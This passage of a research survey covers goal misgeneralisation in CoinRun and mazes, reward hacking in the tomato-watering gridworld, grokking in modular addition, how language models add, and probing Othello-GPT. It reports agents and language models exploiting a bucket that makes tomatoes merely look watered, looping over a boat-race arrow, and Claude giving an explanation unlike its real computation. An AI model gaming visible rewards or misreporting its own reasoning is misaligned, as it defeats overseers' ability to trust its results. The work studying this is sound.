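*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a behavioural test of intention, in which an agent travelling to get the coin should change course once the coin is guaranteed. Putting the coin directly in front of the CoinRun agent doesn't change its course. This is good evidence that the coin isn't its goal, but the agent may either represent the coin and head right anyway or never have learned to represent it.

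Early attempts to examine the agent's internals were inconclusive. *Understanding RL Vision* had found activation patterns that detect objects in the game, including one that seemed to detect coins. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) applied the same tools to levels with moved coins and found no pattern that detected coins independently of their surroundings. Several patterns appeared to respond to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. In a comment on the post, Jacob Hilton pointed out that the model came from a slightly different version of the game, so the test levels differed more from its training levels than the experimenters had realised.

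*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found stronger evidence that the concept was missing. Trinh and colleagues trained a helper network to decide at each step whether the CoinRun agent or an expert should act. A helper that saw the screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. A helper that saw only the agent's internal activations called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one. It tended to call near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's activations don't capture the coin. This evidence is indirect, though, because a helper that does well by detecting ledges may not learn to use weak information about the coin, even if the activations contain it. A probe trained to detect coins would be a more direct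 test.

A maze experiment gave the opposite result. Langosco and colleagues had also trained agents to find cheese in or near the top right-hand corner of a maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one whose cheese had always been within a 5 × 5 region there during training. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

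This network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, and 11 of them track where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these 11 channels with their values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. The network therefore represents the cheese and uses that representation, yet the mouse still sometimes goes to the corner.

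The results probably differ because the agents were trained differently. The cheese could be on any of 25 squares, so the mouse had to locate it, whereas a CoinRun agent could reach the coin without locating it, by going to the right-hand end of the level.

### The tomato-watering gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds. In one, an agent waters tomatoes by walking onto their squares. At each step, every watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out, and the agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that *look* watered. One square puts a bucket over the agent's head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. This setup is a miniature delusion box, and Orseau helped design it. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

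Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes. In the learning curves, both agents reach a high visible reward but do poorly on the hidden score.

In CoinRun the reward was correct and the agent did badly on it once the coin moved, whereas the tomato reward favors using the bucket even during training, so the agent does well on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this kind of error goal misspecification. The tomato result is weaker evidence of what the agent has learned, because an agent that could tell a watered tomato from one that merely looks watered would still get more reward by using the bucket.

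Leike and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the agent has no obvious way to know that the square isn't a clever sprinkler system. They reply that real reward functions have loopholes too, and that people want agents to follow the spirit of an objective. They also think the task is more feasible than it sounds, because an agent that learns a state's value from several sources can notice when one of them is corrupt.

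Human judgement is one such source, but it can leave the same ambiguity. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a program learned a reward function for the tomato world from 1,800 preferences between pairs of runs. The true reward in this version counted only the first visit to each tomato. The preferred runs visited more tomato squares, so the program learned to reward being on a tomato square. An agent trained on the learned reward stayed on one tomato square and collected it repeatedly.

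### When the data fit several goals

A little algebra shows how several goals can fit the same data. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on teaching robots, writes reward as a weighted sum of features. For CoinRun this could be

reward = *w*₁ · coin + *w*₂ · end,

where "coin" is 1 if the agent has reached the coin, "end" is 1 if it has reached the end of the level, and both are otherwise 0. In the training levels the two features always have the same value, so the data establish only that *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 10. The weights (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) all fit perfectly. For a coin in the middle of a level, they predict rewards of 10, 0 and 5.

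Someone could object that the experiment is unfair because the training data didn't determine the goal, so no learner could be blamed for choosing the other one. Langosco and colleagues largely accept the premise. They say misgeneralisation is unavoidable in these environments if the inductive bias doesn't match what the designer intended. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that if a training set-up is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one.

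The objection is right about blame, and CoinRun doesn't prove that the agent was too limited to learn about coins. But the agent still didn't learn to pursue them, and this couldn't be seen from its training score. Langosco and colleagues reply that the conditions for this failure are easily met, because almost every real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies, so training data normally fit several goals.

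Agents also followed the proxy in some experiments where the data did determine the goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on maze levels, a small share of which (α) separated the goal from the proxy. In two of their three tasks, agents kept following the proxy until α reached about 10%. In the third, an α of 1% was enough to stop them from following it.

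They also explain why rare counterexamples can have so little effect. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of training levels separate the goal from the proxy. An agent that follows the proxy perfectly and fails all of those levels loses at most α on average. With α = 0.01, its average score is within 0.01 of the best possible, and training often stops further from the optimum than that.

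Their remedy is to train on levels with high regret, meaning the best achievable score minus the agent's actual score. A proxy-following agent can have a regret near 1 on a separating level, however rare such levels are, so a program that looks for high regret will keep selecting them. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every version of this method worked at α = 1%, where ordinary training failed. The method needs a reliable reward on the separating levels and a good estimate of the best achievable score. In a task with keys and chests, one version with a poor estimate did worse than ordinary training.

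When several goals fit the training data, it is hard to predict which one a learner's inductive bias will favour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, matching colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained on one object and then another also kept some of their attraction to the first. The agents chose fairly consistently between unfamiliar objects. A single score per object predicted the favourite in 89.73% of pairs that were not used to fit the scores. A model with only a few parameters could also predict much of this behaviour from the training history.

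These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but not how often. In another gridworld, agents collect shields against monsters. One of the researchers who worked on it recalls in *More examples of goal misgeneralization* that they had to adjust the set-up "quite a bit" to get clean results. At first the agent ran away from the monsters, so the team made the monsters faster.

### Extending a goal beyond its training cases

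An agent that noticed the ambiguity could look for more information. Armstrong and colleagues tried this with ACE, a proprietary algorithm for "concept extrapolation", or extending a concept learned in training to new environments. ACE explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and compared its observations with its training data. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then supply a single bit of information by picking the right function after looking at one typical image for each.

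After further training on the chosen reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, up from 59.13%. A version that pursued the average of both candidate reward functions, with no human choosing between them, got it in 65.42%. The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is too strong, since the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Some misses may reflect poor play rather than a wrong goal, but it's hard to tell because the comparison includes no agent trained on the true reward with moved coins. ACE also had access to the new kind of level before the test.

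Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask an expert for help when it was uncertain. This improved its results, but it usually asked at the far right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random times worked better. An agent whose activations don't register the coin can't become more uncertain because the coin is in the wrong place.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot looks for gaps in what people have shown it. If people care about a feature, such as how a cup is held, it should vary little across their demonstrations. A feature that varies widely may be unimportant, or the demonstrations may have left it unspecified, so the robot asks for new demonstrations that focus on that feature. People gave more informative demonstrations when the robot explained which feature it was unsure about. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses the same detection method to direct people's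 attention when they compare two behaviours. Looking for wide variation wouldn't expose the problem in CoinRun, though, because every successful demonstration would end both at the coin and at the right-hand end of the level.

### Language models in the same tests

A language model has been trained on text about coins and tomatoes, so it might infer the intended goal where a network trained from scratch couldn't. It can still learn a proxy for that goal from examples. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts a test in which Gopher, a DeepMind language model, evaluated expressions and could ask for missing values. It asked a question even when no values were missing. It had learned to ask a minimum number of questions instead of asking only for missing values.

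In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put four language models from 2025 into text versions of the gridworlds. The prompts included the grid and the available actions but not the goal. The table shows the models' average scores for watering tomatoes.

| Model | Tomatoes that looked watered (visible reward) | Tomatoes really watered (hidden score) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
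| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret the gaps for the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct has no gap, which is consistent with never using the bucket. But even GPT-5-mini's visible reward is far below what an agent that stayed in the bucket would get, so the models may have been wandering more than deliberately exploiting the bucket. The maxima are also rough, because Çağatan and Zhao inferred them from the 2017 paper, which allowed 100 steps per episode instead of 50.

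Çağatan and Zhao used another gridworld, a boat race, to test whether the missing instructions caused the problem. In the race, an agent can collect reward by moving back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without being told, so a model could guess the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward, the models settled into moving back and forth over the arrow.

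*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed a language model crossing a grid and found that it encodes a rough map of its own position and the goal's, and that its actions broadly fit that map. Reading the map took a nonlinear probe, so this is weaker evidence that the model represents it than success with a simpler probe would be.

An agent can also score well while misunderstanding its environment. One gridworld contains a square that may shut the agent down, and the agent should neither avoid the square nor disable it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a hidden score of 41.27, about the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it mistook the square, marked "I", for an item to collect. It walked straight onto the square, and when it was shut down, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

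## A small network that learned modular addition

In the maze and coin experiments, researchers had to use an agent's route and a few of its activations to infer what it had learned. But researchers have worked out almost the whole calculation that a network trained on addition modulo 113 performs, so it is a good case for asking whether using a general rule amounts to understanding.

### Memorising first, generalising later

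Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation such as addition or division modulo 97, and tested whether they could fill in the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network wasn't told that 5 comes after 4. It could learn how the symbols were related only from the equations.

In one run, a network trained on half of the division table. It got nearly all of the training equations right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps. It took nearly a million steps to do as well on the held-back equations. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement "grokking".

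Networks trained on less of a table took longer to generalise. For one operation, when training used about 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% raised the typical training time by 40–50%. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the networks didn't get beyond memorising in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table, although the data followed a simple rule.

The sudden jump alone reveals little about what a network has learned, even though it looks like a moment of insight. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, which only fits a weighted sum to data. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

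### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After around 10,000 passes through these pairs, it also answered nearly all the others correctly. The researchers then studied its parameters and activations to find out how.

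The procedure resembles reading a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the hand passes 12 and starts again. If the 113 numbers sit around a circle, adding a number means moving that many places around it, and a full turn leads back to the starting point, so no separate step is needed to subtract 113.

The network places the numbers on five circles, each with a different spacing between neighbouring numbers. On circle *k*, each number is *k*/113 of a full turn past the previous one, so the number *a* is at the angle 2π*ka*/113. The values of *k* in this network are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle.

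Take 60 + 70. On circle 14, leaving out full turns, 60 is at 156.1° and 70 is at 242.1°. The network combines them using the identity

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*,

which gives (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.786. This is the cosine of 38.2°, the sum of the two angles minus a full turn. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer *c* by how closely its angle matches, and adds up the scores from the five circles:

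score(*c*) = sum over *k* of cos(2π*k*(60 + 70 − *c*)/113).

For *c* = 17, the bracket is 130 − 17 = 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. The total is 5, the highest possible. For *c* = 18, the total is −1.97.

One circle would not be enough. Eight steps on circle 14 come to 112/113 of a turn, so 25 is almost in the same place as 17 and scores 0.998 there. The other circles separate them, and 25 ends up with a total of 1.40. The closest wrong answers, 1 and 33, get 2.59. (The real network weights the circles somewhat differently, but the correct answer still gets the maximum from each.)

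This formula, with fitted weights, accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Ablations, which delete part of a calculation to see what depends on it, are stronger evidence. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores significantly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When Nanda and colleagues removed the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from the activations that produce the scores, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

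Nanda and colleagues couldn't isolate the step that applies the trigonometric identity, although about 85% of the neurons (the individual activations in the layer before the scores) closely fit simple formulas built from sines and cosines.

### What changed before the jump

Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for them earlier in training. They kept only those frequencies and measured the loss, then removed only those frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs.

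For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing those frequencies hurt its performance on the training pairs more and more, so the network was gradually replacing stored answers with the rule. Its performance on the held-back pairs hardly changed in this period. It jumped only after 9,400 passes, as the network lost its remaining stored answers.

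The likely cause is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter a little at each training step. The rule gives the same answers as memorising but needs smaller parameters, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks didn't grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, describes later work that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a generalising one. Researchers used this account to predict, correctly, that a network could also go from generalising back to memorising.

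In a behavioural test at 9,000 passes, the network would have seemed only to have memorised its training examples, even though it had already learned much of the rule. So a network that fails on new cases may still have learned part of the concept. But researchers can make these measurements only if they know the procedure the network ends up with, and Nanda and colleagues couldn't use them to predict when the jump would come.

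### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks trained on the same task may work differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary self-attention, while others gave every token the same fixed weight. The researchers examined one network of each kind in detail. Both had perfect accuracy and arranged the numbers in circles.

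The network with ordinary attention followed the procedure above, which Zhong and colleagues named the Clock. The Clock involves multiplying values that depend on the two numbers, which is harder with fixed attention. The network with fixed attention instead averaged the two points on the circle to get a point inside it, and found the answer from that point's direction. Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza, because it amounts to finding which slice the point is in.

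The Pizza has a weakness. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the exact centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The score for an answer *c* is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks to zero for opposite pairs:

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/59)| · cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/59).

When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right and failed completely for certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the Clock network got them all right. Two networks can therefore give identical answers to every question in the table and still have different weak points.

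Many networks used other procedures. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was lower for deeper ones. Some arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain how those networks worked.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks and Pizzas are versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13, must be 10. Each remainder rules out most candidates, and only one number fits both. Each circle in a network narrows down the answer less exactly, by favouring a group of candidates that are close together on that circle. Only the right answer is in the favoured group on every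 circle. This account predicts that the number of circles need grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found that pattern in Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further, claiming that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't arise naturally in practice. They examined hundreds of networks and found that both kinds of transformer begin by adding the two points, as in the Pizza. They found the same pattern in a trained Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published.

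*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) seems to conflict with the claim by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues. It reports that the scores of networks for addition modulo 31 fit the Clock formula, and that adding the Pizza formula barely improves the fit. Both findings can be true, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the first layer, while *Grokking Can Be Steered* describes the final scores. The paper also shows that the Clock formula explains 81% of the variation in artificial scores generated from the Pizza formula alone, so a good fit is weak evidence about which procedure a network uses.

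Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the comparison includes. McCracken and colleagues note that programmers consider a search algorithm the same even when it is implemented with different data structures. By that standard, the circular networks share an algorithm. It may extend beyond them, since *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same products of sines and cosines in a model that receives images of two numbers and generates an image of their sum. The frequencies a network uses are an accidental detail, because the random values of its parameters before training determine them (*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, 2026).

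### How language models add

A language model trains on sums that appear in ordinary text, not on a complete table of them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that four such models use for arithmetic. They found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get most answers right.

Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. When Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, works out 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns and raise the scores of other groups of numbers. The answer, 158, ends up with the highest score because many neurons each raise it a little. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of separate rules of thumb that are each reliable only in a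 limited range of cases. They assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic, though by a fairly loose standard. They drew up the types by looking at the neurons, and a neuron qualified if the sums that activated it had more than 60% overlap with those predicted by the heuristic.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came to a different conclusion about three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. They found that the models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 10 numbers tracks the last digit. In 36 + 59, the 6 is at 216° and the 9 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, the position of 5, the last digit of 95.

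They tested whether the models rely on the helix by replacing activations. For example, one could give the model 20 + 59, replace its activations for 20 with the values that the helix formula predicts for 36, and measure how much the score for 95 rises. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, these replacements raised the new answer's score by an average of 7.21 at the best layer. The model's real activations for the new number raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. Later layers build a helix for the sum and read the answer from it. Like Nanda and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the trigonometric step itself, and they accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use.

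*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers built a substitute for the model with parts that are easier to interpret, used it to form hypotheses, and tested these by intervening on the real model. One path approximated the sum, while another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two gave 95.

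But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training text, but learned to do arithmetic separately. The method it described is a correct way to add, but it isn't how the model got the answer. An explanation can therefore show that a model knows a method without showing that the model used it. The tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and the substitute is an imperfect copy of the model.

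### Do these findings conflict?

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that reads the circle of 10 and activates only when the value is high enough would respond to sums whose last digit falls in a certain range, which looks like a heuristic to anyone studying that neuron alone. Each circle in the small network is also unreliable on its own, since circle 14 barely separates 17 from 25. Claude's two paths fit either description.

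The remaining disagreement is about how uniform the method is. The small network applies the same formula to every pair, whereas a collection of heuristics may handle some cases well, others badly and some not at all. Kantamneni and Tegmark's accuracy figures suggest that coverage was uneven. On sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%. All three were less accurate on larger numbers, where a perfect clock should do equally well. The helix also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three.

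A mixture of methods seems the most likely explanation. Lindsey and colleagues found such a mixture in a different task, where Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but a direct route from Dallas to Austin also contributed. When the researchers replaced the activations for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Larger or newer models may add in other ways.

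### From a rule to understanding

The small network uses a general rule to compute remainders, and the ablations show that it depends on that rule. These results don't prove that the network understands addition.

Power and colleagues give one reason for doubt. Because the numbers are arbitrary symbols, a network can't distinguish addition modulo *p* − 1 from multiplication of non-zero numbers modulo *p*, if *p* is prime. For example, when *p* = 5, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are the remainders of 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³. Multiplying powers of 2 means adding their exponents, so 2 × 4 = 3 modulo 5 corresponds to 1 + 2 = 3. Replacing each number with its exponent turns the multiplication table modulo 5 into the addition table modulo 4. The network learns a structure that both operations share, and that structure counts as addition only by a convention outside the network.

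Freeborn can reply that his definition allows for such conventions, and that every representation needs them. That seems right, but people who understand addition can usually do more than fill in one table. They can also count objects, add a third number and switch to another modulus. The small network can't take these tasks as input, so its not doing them isn't evidence of confusion. It is only a reason to limit the claim about what the network has learned to the remainders modulo 113.

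Freeborn concludes that deep learning systems often understand things, but in a "fractured" way. Their internal terms don't match the natural ones, and their competence is often spread over many locally reliable pieces instead of a few reusable principles. The small network shows the mismatch in terms, since it uses sines and cosines where people use whole numbers. The language models look more like a collection of locally reliable pieces.

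A critic could object that a pocket calculator also follows a general rule, and hardly anyone thinks it understands addition. Freeborn calls his notion of understanding deliberately "thin", so he could accept that the calculator understands sums in this limited sense. Anyone who wants a richer notion has to say what else understanding requires. If it requires connections to other knowledge, Claude 3.5 Haiku has more of them than the small network, since it can at least describe how to carry a digit. But the small network follows a more uniform rule, so ranking the two by how well they understand addition means deciding whether connections or uniformity matters more.

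## A language model trained on Othello moves

The addition network received both numbers directly. But in many tasks, the right answer depends on something missing from the input, which a model that understood the task would have to infer. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it the board. They then checked whether its activations represented the board.

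Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. Every trapped disc then changes colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, and the current colours determine which moves are legal.

### Legal moves without a board

Othello starts with four discs on the centre squares, which leaves 60 squares to play on, and each of these was a token. The network received no rules and no picture of the board, so it had to learn even that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

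In games absent from training, the network's first choice of move was illegal 5.17% of the time after training on championship games and 0.01% of the time after training on random games. An untrained network chose an illegal move 93.29% of the time.

Othello has far too many possible games to memorise. To test directly whether the network relied on memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data. The retrained network still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. Some of the same boards can arise from other openings, but the network's input is only moves, so it couldn't have memorised the removed sequences.

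### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. They used linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, and nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks. For comparison, they also trained both kinds of probe on an untrained network. The table shows the accuracy at the best layer for the version of the model trained on random games.

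| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 73.3% | 79.6% |
| Nonlinear | 74.6% | 98.3% |

Probes do fairly well even on an untrained network, because it passes on some information about the moves. Training the network improved the linear probe's accuracy only slightly, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

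In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear representation of the board in the same network by classifying each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), instead of as black or white. In their tests, a linear probe for mine and theirs reached 99.6% accuracy, while one for black and white reached at most 75.0%.

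A little algebra explains the difference. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal. A linear probe for black would need weights *a*, *b* and *c* that make *am* + *bt* + *c* positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require

*a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0,

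which add up to *c* > 0. The two white cases require

*a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0,

which add up to *c* < 0. No weights can do both. A nonlinear probe can combine *m* and *t*, so it could recover the colours from a network that had stored them in another form.

In hindsight, "mine" and "theirs" are the natural categories, because the rules are the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues warn about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. A probe can find only what its designer chooses to look for, so a failed probe may mean that the information is missing or that the network encodes it differently from the way the designer described it. Whether a representation is linear also depends on the description. If a network that computes gravity stores the square of a distance, it represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law uses the square.

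### When the probe does the work

The opposite risk is that a probe succeeds because it has learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this, using probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model.

Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same list of 45 tags. "Cat" might count as a preposition and "the" as a verb, in every sentence where they occur. ELMo has no reason to encode these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define

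selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose someone has to choose between the two probes in this table, which come from their results.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but 21.6 points more accurate at memorising random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the nonlinear probe to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

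Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make the word easier to identify.

This problem persists in recent work. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports on 591 nonlinear probes that fitted their training examples well. On new examples, 426 of them ranked the right answer in their top ten less than 10% of the time, so those 426 had mostly memorised the training examples.

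*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they always give a word the same label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb in English. The best strategy for a control task is therefore pure memorisation, unlike in a real language task. Selectivity thus measures how readily a probe memorises words, but a probe might also go wrong by reading a feature that accompanies the intended one. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be detecting the identity of the word.

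In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) applied a check of this kind to Othello-GPT. Garg measured how well a program could guess the board from who had placed each disc and when, without working out which discs changed colour. This baseline was 80% accurate at classifying squares as black, white or empty. A linear probe for the same categories was 74% accurate, so placement information alone could account for its score.

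For better probes, Garg calculates what share of the gap between the floor and a perfect score they close:

(probe − floor) / (1 − floor).

A nonlinear probe for black and white scored 89%, which closes (0.89 − 0.80) / 0.20, or 45%, of the gap between the 80% floor and a perfect score. This figure is cautious because Garg trained on fewer positions than Li and colleagues did. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92% of the gap above a similar floor. This is the strongest probing evidence that the network represents the board. A weighted sum of placed discs can't do nearly as well, so the network itself must have computed most of the colour changes.

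### Present or used

Activations can also contain information that doesn't affect the output, like the information about ink in Yetman's map of Toronto. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a language model had to choose between about 50 candidates. When the model chose wrongly, a linear probe could still read the right answer from the model's last layer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

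The right answer can reach the model's output scores even when the model chooses the wrong option, so a wrong choice doesn't show that the model lost the answer after that layer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example. Suppose the right answer *Z* is 0 or 1, and the model gives option 0 a score of 0 and option 1 a score of *Z* − 2. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the model always chooses option 0, even when the right answer is 1. Yet anyone who sees the second score can tell which answer is right.

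Intervening on a network's internal board tests more directly whether the network uses it. Suppose black has opened with C5, which turns the white disc on D5 black. White can now play C4, C6 or E6. If D5 were still white, the legal moves would be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. So if changing D5 to white in the internal board makes the network stop predicting C6 and start predicting B5, D3 and F5, the network is using that board.

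Li and colleagues made 2,000 such changes, half of them to boards that no legal game can produce. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to the new colour, then repeated this at each later layer. In an example they examined, an edit at only one layer didn't last, because the next layer restored the original colour. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move omitted as an error.

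The predictions made before the edits averaged 2.68 errors on the ordinary boards and 2.59 on the impossible ones. After the edits, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. The result for impossible boards is particularly useful because the training games couldn't have contained such boards.

With a linear probe, Nanda and colleagues could make the edit by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

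Li and colleagues also edited one square at a time to see which squares a prediction depended on. In the network trained on random games, predictions almost always depended on the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, they depended on more of the board, as one would expect if that network had learned strategy from expert play.

But the network's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did, and this became more common as the game went on. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may also have simpler methods for this stage, because an empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. Editing the internal board still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11 late in the game, so the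 network seems to use both the board and these simpler methods.

### How an intervention can mislead

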